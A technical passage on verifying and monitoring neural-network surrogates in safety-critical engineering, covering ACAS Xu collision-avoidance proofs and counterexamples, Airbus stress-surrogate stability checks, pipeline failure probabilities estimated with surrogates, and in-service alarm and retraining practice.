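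Encoding a logic problem as a network shows why verification is difficult. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "a or not b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit max(0, b − a − c) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output is the sum of x − max(0, 2x − 1) over all the variables, which is zero only if each variable is exactly 0 or 1. A program that can always decide whether the first output can reach 1 while the second is 0 can therefore solve any 3-SAT problem.

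*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. The organisers know the correct answers in advance, so these networks also reveal bugs in the verification programs.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and practical cases can be much easier. A network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off units, but bounds may rule out nearly all of them in a small input region.

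### What current tools can handle

Thirteen programs took part in the 2026 competition, which tested them on networks of widely varying size. Programs earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, adjusts their slopes to tighten them, and splits the problem into cases when necessary. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new entrant whose developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

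| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 |
| Surrogate for power-grid optimisation | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 |
| Image recognition (VGGNet16) | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the networks entered, which were not necessarily solved, since a program that ran out of time scored no points. Some of the VGGNet16 properties also allow only one pixel to vary.

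A separate experiment that Ladner and colleagues describe gives a better idea of what is feasible. It used six image-recognition networks trained to make proofs easier. Given 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN settled about 95% of 60,000 properties. The undecided share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

Network size is only a rough guide to how hard verification will be. Another benchmark rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify, by adding units that computed bounds cannot show to be always on or always off. More inputs and wider input ranges also make proofs harder, which matters for surrogates that must work over a large domain.

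Even a correct proof may not apply exactly to the installed network. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and different hardware may round differently. An output proved to be just within a limit can therefore fall outside it. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter property than they need.

### ACAS Xu and its table

ACAS Xu warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions and advises them how to turn. It can advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed. Its designers calculated the advice in advance and stored it as a table of scores. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain the calculation, which repeatedly updates the score Q of each advisory a in each state s:

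Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over possible next states s′, T is the probability of reaching each one, and the maximum is over the next advisories a′. R penalises near mid-air collisions and unnecessary alerts, and γ gives later events slightly less weight. The aircraft follows the advisory with the highest score.

The table was too large for the onboard computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the raw scores take up hundreds of gigabytes, and that even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GiB of memory. A current flight-management computer has 512 MB.

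Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to approximate the scores. Each has six layers of 50 ReLUs and covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together they need about a thousandth of the table's storage.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex algorithm from linear constraints to ReLUs, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One was that the system must advise a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took days, and a few did not finish. The same properties are still a standard test, but the competition now allows less than two minutes for each.

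### From one decision to a whole encounter

Each Reluplex property concerns a single decision, but the system makes a new one every second, and each turn changes the geometry used for the next. Suppose it advises left when the intruder is slightly to the right, and right when the intruder is slightly to the left. Each decision is sensible on its own, but an aircraft that keeps crossing the line between the two cases may alternate between left and right turns and fly almost straight ahead into the intruder. Proving that every decision is reasonable does not rule this out, because the proof does not include the aircraft's motion.

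Julian and Kochenderfer included it. They built two simplified open-source systems, one with vertical and one with horizontal advisories, and divided the possible encounters into small cells. Their method then has four steps:

1. Use a verification program to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere in each cell.
2. Start with all the cells in which an encounter can begin.
3. Calculate where the aircraft could be one second later under any of those advisories, and mark every cell that this region touches.
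4. Repeat step 3 until a near mid-air collision becomes reachable or the set of marked cells stops changing.

A near mid-air collision means a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The method may mark cells that the aircraft cannot reach, because it assumes that any advisory possible in a cell could occur anywhere in it. If the method marks no collision cell, the system is safe under the assumed motion, but a marked collision cell may reflect either a real danger or the approximation.

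The vertical system passed verification with an intruder in level flight. The proof still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², although the guaranteed separation when the aircraft first came close horizontally shrank from 390 feet to 101 feet. The proof failed at 6 ft/s².

Pilot delay caused the same kind of problem. A pilot still following an advisory from up to three seconds earlier could cross the intruder's altitude, trigger a reversed advisory, and then cross that altitude again. Preventing a second reversal made the proof hold again.

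Verifying the horizontal system took 14.8 billion checks and 227 hours of processor time. The proof guaranteed 1,046 feet of separation, but only for an aircraft flying at 200 ft/s and an intruder flying straight at 185 ft/s. A collision cell became reachable when slightly different turn rates were allowed, or when the measured position had a 5% error. Networks that were retrained to alert more readily could tolerate turn-rate differences of 0.2 degrees per second.

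### Unsafe encounters in the prototype

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the original 45 networks over their full range of speeds. They made assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

One method for verifying aircraft collision-avoidance networks works backwards from collisions. For each group of colliding states, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and keeps the states in which the networks would have given the necessary advisory. It repeats this until it reaches the start of an encounter or has no states left. To keep the number of checks finite, it rounds positions, headings and speeds to a grid and runs the networks only at those values. It then replays any collision with the original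 networks, without rounding.

Bak and Tran usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's relative angle jumped from −180° to 180°. They suspect that this jump in the input caused the collision.

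Random simulation rarely finds these cases. For aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 17 collisions, or about one in 88,000. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the rate was about one in 21 million.

Compression may not have caused the collisions. In another counterexample, the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear, so a perfect copy of the table might have failed too. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range at which the system starts to give advice.

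Their results are compatible with the 2019 proof, which covered different networks and one pair of speeds. At those speeds, their method also proved the prototype safe with rounded inputs in about a minute. It proved the same for any intruder speed when the aircraft itself flew at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. Just below that range, at 964 ft/s, they found another collision when using the original networks.

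A yes-or-no proof also treats a one-in-a-billion collision like a common one. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, instead calculate an upper bound on the probability P of reaching an unsafe state from each cell c:

P(c) = max Σ T(c′ | c, a) P(c′)

The maximum is over the advisories a that the network could give in the cell, and the sum is over the next cells c′. Unsafe cells have a probability of 1. The bound is only as good as the assumed probabilities of the aircraft's movements.

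### Storing the network's mistakes

A safety net guarantees agreement with the table even if the network is sometimes wrong. It stores the table's answer wherever the network's answer might differ. At each decision, the system checks for a stored answer and uses the network only if there is none.

Damour and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021, and Christensen and colleagues describe how it worked. For one pair of speeds and no vertical separation, the table's grid lines divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes. A bound-propagation program checked whether the network's advisories agreed with the table throughout each box, including the space between grid points, and exact solvers tried the boxes it could not settle. Every box without a proof went into the safety net, the part of the table kept in memory. This part was small because the two best networks agreed with the table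 in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center used a simpler check in their August 2026 study. They ran the networks at every grid point of the simplified horizontal and vertical systems and stored each point where the advisory was wrong. (A MiB is about 5% more than a megabyte.)

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
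| Average agreement with table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

They report that storage falls by almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and slightly more than one for the vertical system. But they measure these reductions against the 4 GiB needed for the much larger ACAS X table. The simplified tables in Julian and Kochenderfer's work took up only 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB, so the reductions relative to those tables are roughly eightfold and fivefold.

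Even these savings come mostly from discarding the scores and keeping only the best advisory. Without a network, a plain list with one byte per grid point would need about 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB, but a list using half a byte per point would need only about 17 MiB. Their study is therefore stronger evidence for the guarantee than for the saving. A network may be more useful for the full-size table, which they did not test.

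The guarantee covers only agreement with the table, and only at the grid points. During flight, the system rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point, whereas the original table-based systems interpolate between points. The horizontal grid has 41 bearings to the intruder. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, and rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 10,000 feet, a 4.5° change shifts the intruder's position in the system's calculation sideways by about 785 feet, which is more than the 500 feet that define a near mid-air collision.

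A safety net also reproduces any unsafe advice in the table, so engineers still need to analyze the aircraft's motion. Rounding the inputs makes this analysis easier, because Bak and Tran's backward search applies directly to systems with rounded inputs.

### Stability of a stress surrogate

When a network replaces a simulation code, engineers prove more general properties. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, proved such properties for an Airbus research prototype that predicts 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads. The network has two hidden layers of 165 ReLUs each and about 77,000 parameters. Airbus wants to use such predictions to plan maintenance for each aircraft.

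The property to be verified is local stability, meaning that a small change in the loads should cause only a small change in the stresses. If each load varies by up to 5%, every predicted stress must stay within 5% of its original value, or within 1 unit if that value is between −10 and 10. Airbus had previously tested this by random sampling, but 216 loads have about 10⁶⁵ combinations of highest and lowest values alone, too many to test exhaustively.

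Ducoffe and colleagues checked 1,000 test points in three stages. They first used the network's gradients to search for counterexamples, then tried to prove stability with linear bounds, and finally gave the undecided points to an exact solver. The table shows two versions of the network, trained for 2 and 500 epochs (passes through the training data).

| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable, counterexample found | 442 | 448 |
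| Stable, proved with linear bounds | 554 | 529 |
| Stable, proved by exact solver | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The three stages resolved every point and proved stability for 55.8% and 55.2% of them. Each proof covers all load changes around one test point, but the 1,000 regions together make up a tiny part of the input space.

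Stability is weak evidence of accuracy. The network trained for only two epochs was slightly more stable than the one trained for 500, and a network that always predicted the same stresses would be perfectly stable.

An accurate network can also fail a stability check. Suppose a stress equals the difference between two loads, 100 and 80, which is 20. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the correct stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29, an increase of 45%. Some of the unstable points may therefore reflect the physics rather than network error, and engineers would need to run the original simulation at the counterexamples to find out. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest investigating looser limits.

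Later work at Airbus tried to train the networks to be more stable. Ducoffe reported in a 2024 presentation that about 40% of the outputs caused most of the problems. For five of these outputs, the team trained separate networks with a penalty whenever the computed bounds exceeded the stability limits. Attacks on these networks succeeded 5–10% less often than on the earlier ones.

### Does braking distance always increase?

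Engineers may want to prove that a braking-distance surrogate is monotonic, for example that the predicted distance never falls as landing speed rises. The overestimation method in the previous section makes a network monotonic by restricting its weights. Verification can instead check whether a network trained without that restriction is monotonic.

ReLU networks suit this check because they are piecewise linear, with each piece corresponding to a combination of on and off units. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that visits every piece in the region and checks the sign of its slope. In the two-unit example, the slopes are 0, 1 and 0, so the output never decreases. If a slope has the wrong sign, the method also shows where the violation occurs.

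For ReLU networks, monotonicity is no harder to check than stability, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), and the same solvers can check both. Exact checking is harder for networks with smooth sigmoid functions, which have no linear pieces.

In *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs*, Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) applied a solver to a network that predicts aircraft braking distance. Their method also accepts categorical inputs, which could include a runway's surface condition. It gives lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails, and further computation narrows the gap between them. For example, if the solver has proved monotonicity in 97% of the space, found that it fails in 1% and not yet settled the other 2%, the failing share is between 1% and 3%. Engineers can then check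 whether the failures lie in conditions that an aircraft could meet on landing.

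## Pipeline failure probabilities computed with surrogates

Engineers use structural reliability analysis to estimate the probability that a corroded pipeline will burst. A formal proof can rule out unsafe outputs within a region of inputs, but it cannot rule out a burst, because thin steel, a deep defect and high pressure may always coincide. A surrogate makes the calculation practical, but an error that looks small on a test set can change the estimated probability severalfold.

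### Capacity minus load

The calculation starts from a margin, also called the limit state:

g = capacity − load

For a pipeline, the capacity is the internal pressure that would burst the corroded pipe, and the load is its operating pressure. The pipe fails when g, the capacity minus the load, is negative. Because wall thickness, steel strength and pressure all vary, g has a probability distribution, and the failure probability is the share of that distribution below zero.

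Agrell and Dahl (2020), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis*, work through an example based on guidance from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and pipelines and publishes technical standards. Their capacity formula, which stands in for a finite-element simulation of the pipe wall, is

p = 1.05 × [2ts / (D − t)] × (1 − d/t) / (1 − d/(tQ)), with Q = √(1 + 0.31 l²/(Dt))

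For a pipe with diameter D = 800 mm, wall thickness t = 20 mm and steel strength s = 545 MPa, and a defect with depth d = 6 mm and length l = 200 mm, the capacity is about 26.5 MPa. The average load is 15.75 MPa, so the average margin is about 10.8 MPa.

The reliability index β expresses this margin in standard deviations. For a normally distributed margin,

β = mean of g / standard deviation of g, and P(failure) = Φ(−β)

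where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the example, thickness and strength vary by 3% and 6%, and real pipes scatter around the calculated capacity by 10%. The margin's standard deviation is then about 3.3 MPa, so β is about 3.3 and the failure probability about 5 × 10⁻⁴. But the capacity is a product of several uncertain factors, and its lower tail is thinner than a normal curve's. Numerical integration over the actual distributions gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴.

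For more complicated models, engineers usually draw N random sets of inputs and count the failures. The resulting estimate of the failure probability P has a relative standard error of about 1/√(NP). Agrell and Dahl note that engineers often accept 5%, which takes about 2 million samples when P is 2 × 10⁻⁴. At five seconds per finite-element run, that is almost four months of computing, while a trained surrogate needs seconds or minutes for the same samples.

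### How small errors grow in the tail

Suppose a surrogate's predicted margins are normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The surrogate then gives a failure probability of 1.35 × 10⁻³. If the true margins differ from the predictions by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the true margins have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, and the true failure probability is about 3.6 × 10⁻³. If the surrogate instead overstates every margin by 0.3, the true probability is about 3.5 × 10⁻³.

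The same errors do more damage when failures are rarer:

| Mean predicted margin | Surrogate's failure probability | True value with random error of 0.5 | True value with margins overstated by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 1.6 times higher | 2.0 times higher |
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 times higher | 2.6 times higher |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 times higher | 3.4 times higher |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 13.5 times higher | 4.5 times higher |

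In the pipeline example, when the surrogate gives a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the true probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁴ if the surrogate overstates the capacity by 5%. If it overstates the capacity by 9%, the true probability is above 10⁻³, the limit that Agrell and Dahl use for this pipe. Either surrogate would probably count as accurate in a test report.

### Adding surrogate error or reporting it separately

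The calculation with a random error of 0.5 added the surrogate's error to the physical variability. This gives the right average failure probability, but it can hide how uncertain that probability is.

If 1,000 similar pipes each have a predicted margin of 3 ± 1, and the surrogate adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 3.6 of them should fail on average. This average is the same whether the error is independent from pipe to pipe or is one unknown offset shared by all the pipes. Independent errors largely average out, but with a shared offset the expected number of failures depends on the offset and has a 90% range of 0.07 to 15.

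A single combined probability is enough for a decision that depends only on the average, such as comparing expected repair costs. To show with confidence that a pipe meets a limit, engineers must keep the surrogate's error separate. They calculate a failure probability for each plausible version of the surrogate, then report a high percentile of the results. Keeping the error separate is usually safer for neural networks, because a network's errors at similar inputs tend to be similar.

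Agrell and Dahl separate the two kinds of uncertainty in the difference between a pipe's calculated and real capacity. They treat the 10% scatter between pipes as variability and the average difference, which is fixed but unknown, as epistemic. They use laboratory tests to reduce the uncertainty about that average.

### A quadrature method and its blind spot

Tootchi and Du (2025), in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates*, combine the two uncertainties without running one large random simulation inside another. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which supplies a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for the margin at each input. They write the margin as

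g = μ(x) + uσ(x)

where u is a standard normal variable that represents the surrogate's error. For a fixed u, they find the probability of a negative margin with a standard approximation that replaces the failure boundary by a flat or gently curved surface at its most probable point. They repeat this for typically 5 to 20 chosen values of u and take a weighted average, a technique called Gauss–Hermite quadrature. The spread of the separate results shows how much the surrogate's error matters.

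Tootchi and Du's first example is a simple formula with a true failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻³. A surrogate trained on three points, all far from the failure boundary, gave 0.85 × 10⁻³, even with its uncertainty included. The quadrature method integrated that uncertainty accurately, giving a result within 1.3% of 0.85 × 10⁻³, and Tootchi and Du report this difference as the method's error. But the result was 79% below the true value because the surrogate had underestimated its uncertainty.

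The separate failure probabilities had a standard deviation as large as their mean, which was a warning sign, but the true value was still almost four standard deviations above the mean. With more training points, including one close to the boundary, the surrogate gave 5.1 × 10⁻³, which is conservative because it is 28% too high.

A third example used a surrogate trained on ten finite-element simulations of a loaded bracket. The failure probability was about 1.5 × 10⁻³, but the standard deviation due to surrogate error was almost four times as large. This result was not compared with the finite-element model, because the computation would have taken too long.

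This method gives the correct average whenever μ and σ are correct. The spread also depends on the assumption that the surrogate's errors move together, because a single u shifts every prediction in the same direction. If the errors vary from one input to another, they partly cancel, and the actual spread is smaller.

### Spending simulations near the failure boundary

A surrogate doesn't need to be accurate everywhere to give a good failure probability. If it predicts a margin of 14 MPa where the true value is 12, the pipe counts as safe either way. Errors matter where they change the sign of the margin, so active learning concentrates new simulations there:

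1. Run the code at a few spread-out inputs and fit a surrogate that gives a standard deviation.
2. Draw a large number of random inputs and predict the margin at each.
3. Find the input where the sign is least certain, which is where abs(μ)/σ is smallest.
4. Run the code there, refit the surrogate and repeat until the failure probability is precise enough.

Agrell and Dahl refine step 3 by choosing the run they expect to most reduce the uncertainty in the failure probability. They tested this on a standard two-input problem with four separate failure regions and compared their results with those published for other methods, including AK-MCS, a widely used active-learning method.

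| Method | Runs of the original model | Failure probability (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 1,000,000 | 4.42 |
| AK-MCS | 126 | 4.42 |
| Neural network with directional sampling | 165 | 4.1 |
| Neural network with importance sampling | 52 | 5.7 |
| Agrell and Dahl, early stop | 35 | 4.16 to 4.55 |
| Agrell and Dahl, late stop | 65 | 4.35 to 4.44 |

The two neural-network results date from 2005, so they are weak evidence about modern networks. The test model is also a short formula with two inputs, and a pipeline simulation with ten inputs would need more runs.

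The main danger of active learning is that the surrogate confidently predicts safety in a region where the pipeline would fail, because the search then never runs simulations there. Agrell and Dahl reduce this risk by starting from a pessimistic surrogate that predicts failure wherever it has no data, so simulations have to establish that a region is safe. An ordinary neural network does not predict failure by default, and the networks in an ensemble can all make the same wrong prediction far from their training data. Active learning also does not choose its simulations at random, so engineers need separate runs for a statistical guarantee.

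### When another simulation is the wrong purchase

In the pipeline example, Agrell and Dahl let their program choose among simulations, laboratory tests and new measurements of the defect. It stopped when the estimated failure probability was at least four standard deviations from 10⁻³. Over 100 repetitions, each starting from one simulation, the program used on average 23 more simulations, ten laboratory tests and two defect measurements before stopping.

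The defect depth was too uncertain for a verdict, so no number of simulations could have replaced the measurements. But the program evaluated its options only one step ahead. If the cost of a measurement had been set high enough, the program would never have chosen one and would have kept paying for simulations and laboratory tests indefinitely.

*Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (Agrell, Dahl and Hafver, 2021) addressed this with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns a strategy by trial and error. A measurement cost 100 times as much as a simulation. The learned strategy reached a verdict within 40 experiments in 94% of cases, compared with about 60% for both a fixed schedule and random choice. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because a verdict required a gap of only two standard deviations this time. Both studies used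 invented measurements, and both used the capacity formula in place of real finite-element runs, so they show how to allocate a budget but don't validate a surrogate for a real pipe.

### A buried pipe in moving ground

Landslides and frost can bend a buried pipeline until it tears or buckles. In *Physics-Informed Neural Network-based Reliability Analysis of Buried Pipelines*, Taraghi, Li and Adeeb (2025) trained a PINN to predict strain, the relative stretching or compression of the steel. They modelled 90 m of pipe, 508 mm in diameter, with the middle 10 m pushed sideways. The network's inputs were position along the pipe, size of the ground movement, three soil properties and burial depth.

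Taraghi and colleagues trained the network on the governing equations at 20,000 points inside the domain and 1,000 on its boundary, without finite-element results. They then drew 100,000 random combinations of soil and ground movement and counted how often the tensile strain exceeded a limit.

| Tensile strain limit | Without pressure or heating | With 10.26 MPa of pressure and 60 °C of heating |
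|---|---|---|
| 2% | 86.12% | 33.63% |
| 2.5% | 12.07% | 0.001% |

The lowest failure probability, 0.001%, comes from a single failure in 100,000 samples. Sampling error alone gives it a 95% confidence interval of about 0.00003% to 0.006%. A normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation reported for this case, 1.92% and 0.17%, would give a probability of about 0.03%, 30 times as high. The estimate therefore depends on the far tail of the network's predictions, where accuracy is hardest to establish.

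Taraghi and colleagues did not compare the strains or the failure probabilities with a finite-element model. Their evidence of accuracy is a small average residual in the equations, which does not by itself bound the error in the strain. If the network's strains were 0.1 percentage points too low, the 33.63% probability would become roughly 55%, and, under the normal approximation, the probability of exceeding the 2.5% limit would rise about sevenfold.

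The time saved also depends on which method the network is compared with. For 100,000 samples, finite elements would take 138.9 hours on one processor or 23.2 hours on six, but an optimised finite-difference solver takes only 3.3 hours. Training the network took 3.1 hours, so it has a clear advantage over the finite-difference solver only when engineers reuse it. Ten such analyses would take 33.3 hours with the solver, while the network would still take little more than its 3.1 hours of training.

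### Networks checked against burst tests

Predictions of burst pressure are easier to validate than predictions of ground movement, because laboratories can seal a length of corroded pipe and pump in liquid until the pipe ruptures. Such tests are expensive, so developers often train networks on finite-element results instead, as *Artificial Neural Network-Based Failure Pressure Prediction of API 5L X80 Pipeline* describes.

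The simulations used to train surrogates also have errors. *Study on Residual Strength of Pipelines with Single-Point Uniform Corrosion Defects* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a finite-element model with 13 full-scale burst tests and found a mean error of 5.49% and a maximum of 7.8%. Four established formulas had mean errors of 7.84% to 11.95% on the same tests. A network that copied this finite-element model perfectly would still be about 5% off on average. The study also found that burst pressure falls much faster once corrosion has removed more than about 60% of the wall, so training simulations should be more closely spaced in that range.

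In *Prediction of Failure Pressure of Sulfur-Corrosion-Defective Pipelines Based on GABP Neural Networks*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) collected 270 samples from published burst tests and their own simulations. They set aside 15 burst tests that they considered representative and randomly divided the other 255 samples into training, validation and test sets. Their network has ten inputs and one hidden layer of 11 neurons.

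The mean error on the 15 selected tests was 1.7%, and the largest was 4.08%. The largest error on the random test set was 9%, so the selected cases were probably easier than average. The four largest errors among the 15 were all overestimates of the burst pressure, which are dangerous because the pipe would burst at a lower pressure than predicted.

Some of the published test data also look inconsistent. Two pipes with the same diameter, nearly the same wall thickness and almost identical defects, about 7 mm deep and 467 and 489 mm long, had measured burst pressures of 15 and 24.11 MPa. Steel about 60% stronger could explain the difference, but the table of test cases omits the steel's strength. In another group with the same diameter, thickness and defect depth, the pipe with a 200 mm defect withstood more pressure than the one with a 100 mm defect. Some rows may be misaligned, and the 4.08%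 is weak evidence until someone checks the rows against the original tests.

*Failure pressure prediction of pipeline with single corrosion defect* describes an earlier network that was trained only on 71 full-scale burst tests and predicted the failure pressures of other pipes to within 15%. In the worked example, a 9% overestimate was enough to make a failure probability above the limit appear to be within it. None of these networks therefore seems accurate enough to support a failure probability of 10⁻³ without an explicit allowance for its error.

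### What pipeline rules require

Section 192.712 of the US federal pipeline safety regulations requires a suitable method for calculating the remaining strength of corroded gas transmission pipe. It lists ASME's B31G formula and RSTRENG, a more detailed method that follows the shape of the defect. Operators may use another method if it is equally conservative. Under an amendment adopted in 2022, they must notify the regulator before using a less conservative method.

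The section does not mention surrogates or neural networks, so a burst-pressure network would have to qualify as an alternative method. Better accuracy could make this harder if the predictions become less conservative. Zhu and colleagues found that the established formulas generally predicted burst pressures below the measured ones, while their network's predictions were closer and sometimes too high. An operator could restore the conservatism by lowering every prediction by a fixed allowance, much as Ducoffe and colleagues shifted their braking distances upwards. The section also requires operators to account for uncertainty in inspection measurements but sets no specific requirement for a surrogate's error.

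The capacity formula in the worked example comes from the 2017 edition of RP-F101, DNV's recommended practice for corroded pipelines. RP-F101 bases its safety factors on target failure probabilities, which are lower where a failure would have worse consequences. These factors account for errors in the capacity formula and in the measured defect depth. An engineer who replaces the formula with a network cannot assume that the factors still give the target probability, because the network's errors have a different size and distribution.

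DNV has separate guidance on assuring data-driven models, published in 2018, and AI-enabled systems, published in 2023. Both are general frameworks for gathering evidence that a system is fit for purpose. They don't set an acceptable error for a burst-pressure network or give a formula for including the network's error in a failure probability, so the operator has to choose both and justify them for the specific pipeline.

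## Checks and records while a surrogate is in use

Engineers use tests run before approval to set the allowance for a surrogate's error. The allowance stays valid only while the plant, its sensors and the reference code remain as they were during those tests, and all three can change over years of service.

### What changes after approval

Suppose a surrogate predicts the temperature rise across a reactor core from the power and the coolant flow. If the flow meter drifts until it reads 3% too high, the surrogate predicts a rise about 3% too small, even though the network has not changed and every input still looks normal.

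The plant also ages. As deposits build up in heat exchangers, for example, the same inputs lead to different temperatures. A network trained on simulations with clean surfaces cannot account for deposits if none of its inputs describes them. A plant can also leave the approved domain, such as when its owner raises the power or changes the fuel design.

When only the reference code changes, for example because developers correct a fault, the surrogate still reproduces the old version's results. Engineers can run both versions of the code at a sample of inputs to see how much the correction changes the results. If the difference is small, they can add it to the allowance. Otherwise they need new training simulations.

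### Checking the inputs

The simplest defence is software that checks that each input is within its approved range before the network runs. A case can pass every range check and still be far from the training data, as many of the rod-bundle cases were. Engineers can therefore add an alarm based on distance from the training data or on disagreement within an ensemble. They can choose the alarm's false-alarm rate by setting its threshold on familiar cases.

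The missed-alarm rate is much harder to estimate because it depends on conditions that nobody has seen yet. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) suggests leaving some known kinds of novelty out of the training data, then testing the alarm on them. The result applies to future novelties only if the known ones are representative, which engineers cannot check before deployment. Networks also tend to learn only the features their training task requires, so an alarm based on those features can miss a change in other features.

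### Comparing predictions with sensors

If a sensor measures the quantity that the surrogate predicts, software can track the residual:

residual = measured value − predicted value

When a residual is large, engineers can narrow down the cause by running the reference code with the current inputs. If the code agrees with the sensor, the surrogate is probably at fault. If the code agrees with the surrogate, a sensor may have drifted, the plant may have changed, or the code may leave something out.

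Other sensors help to distinguish these possibilities. If a thermometer drifts and its reading is not an input to the model, only its own residual changes, while deposits in a heat exchanger usually affect several temperatures and pressures together.

### Choosing an alarm threshold

In this invented example, a surrogate predicts a coolant temperature every hour. In a healthy plant, the residuals are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 °C. A fault adds 6 °C to every residual. The alarm sounds when the residual exceeds the threshold in either direction.

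| Alarm rule | False alarms per year | Chance of missing the fault at one check |
|---|---|---|
| One residual above 4 °C | about 400 | 16% |
| One residual above 6 °C | about 24 | 50% |
| One residual above 8 °C | about 0.6 | 84% |
| Average of four above 4 °C, independent errors | about 0.14 | 2% |
| Average of four above 4 °C, partly shared errors | about 25 | 10% |

With single residuals, a higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. With a threshold of 6 °C and one real fault every two years, operators get about 48 false alarms for each fault. A single check has a 50% chance of missing the fault, but if the fault persists, five independent checks in a row would all miss it only 3% of the time.

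Averaging four hourly residuals improves both rates if the errors are independent, because the standard deviation of the average falls to 1 °C, but it delays detection by several hours. A surrogate's error often persists while the plant's inputs stay similar, however. The last row shows the case where half the variance comes from an error shared by all four residuals, which raises false alarms from one every seven years to about 25 a year. Engineers therefore need to measure how residuals vary over time as well as how large they are.

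### Reruns and fallback models

Some important quantities, such as the temperature at the hottest point on the fuel, have no sensor. Engineers can still check the surrogate by periodically rerunning the full simulation for cases that arose in service. If they choose 59 cases independently at random and every error is within the allowance, Wilks' formula gives 95% confidence that the error is within the allowance in at least 95% of such cases. At one rerun a night, this takes about two months. They can also rerun the cases closest to the safety limit, but must count those separately because they are not a random sample. All these reruns measure only the difference between the surrogate and the simulation (S − C), so they cannot detect errors in the simulation itself.

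After an alarm, the system needs a safe alternative to the surrogate. An offline study can return to the original code, but a live system may need a faster fallback, such as a conservative formula. The safety nets for aircraft collision avoidance store the correct outputs for known network errors, but a general fallback must also handle errors that nobody has listed. The fallback must be valid in the conditions that trigger it. A formula fitted to the same narrow set of experiments as the network may fail where the network does.

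The National Academies also recommend that systems respond to uncertainty by gathering more information or acting more cautiously. For example, operators could lower a reactor's power until a full simulation finishes.

### Retraining without learning the fault

The National Academies call for an "outer loop" in which engineers detect new conditions, collect data on them and retrain the system. For a surrogate that learns from plant data, automatic retraining can hide a fault, because it fits the network to faulty readings. If a thermometer drifts by 0.1 °C a month and the network retrains every month, the residual may never grow much beyond 0.1 °C, even after three years, when the reading is 3.6 °C wrong.

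Retraining also changes the weights, so earlier test errors, calibration samples and formal proofs no longer apply. Engineers can keep the approved version in service while the new one runs alongside it without influencing the plant. They then test the new version on fresh data, and on the old cases to check that it has not become worse there. The National Academies recommend that a separate team specify and collect the data for verification. Keeping the old version lets engineers return to it if the new one fails.

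### Sensor monitoring in nuclear plants

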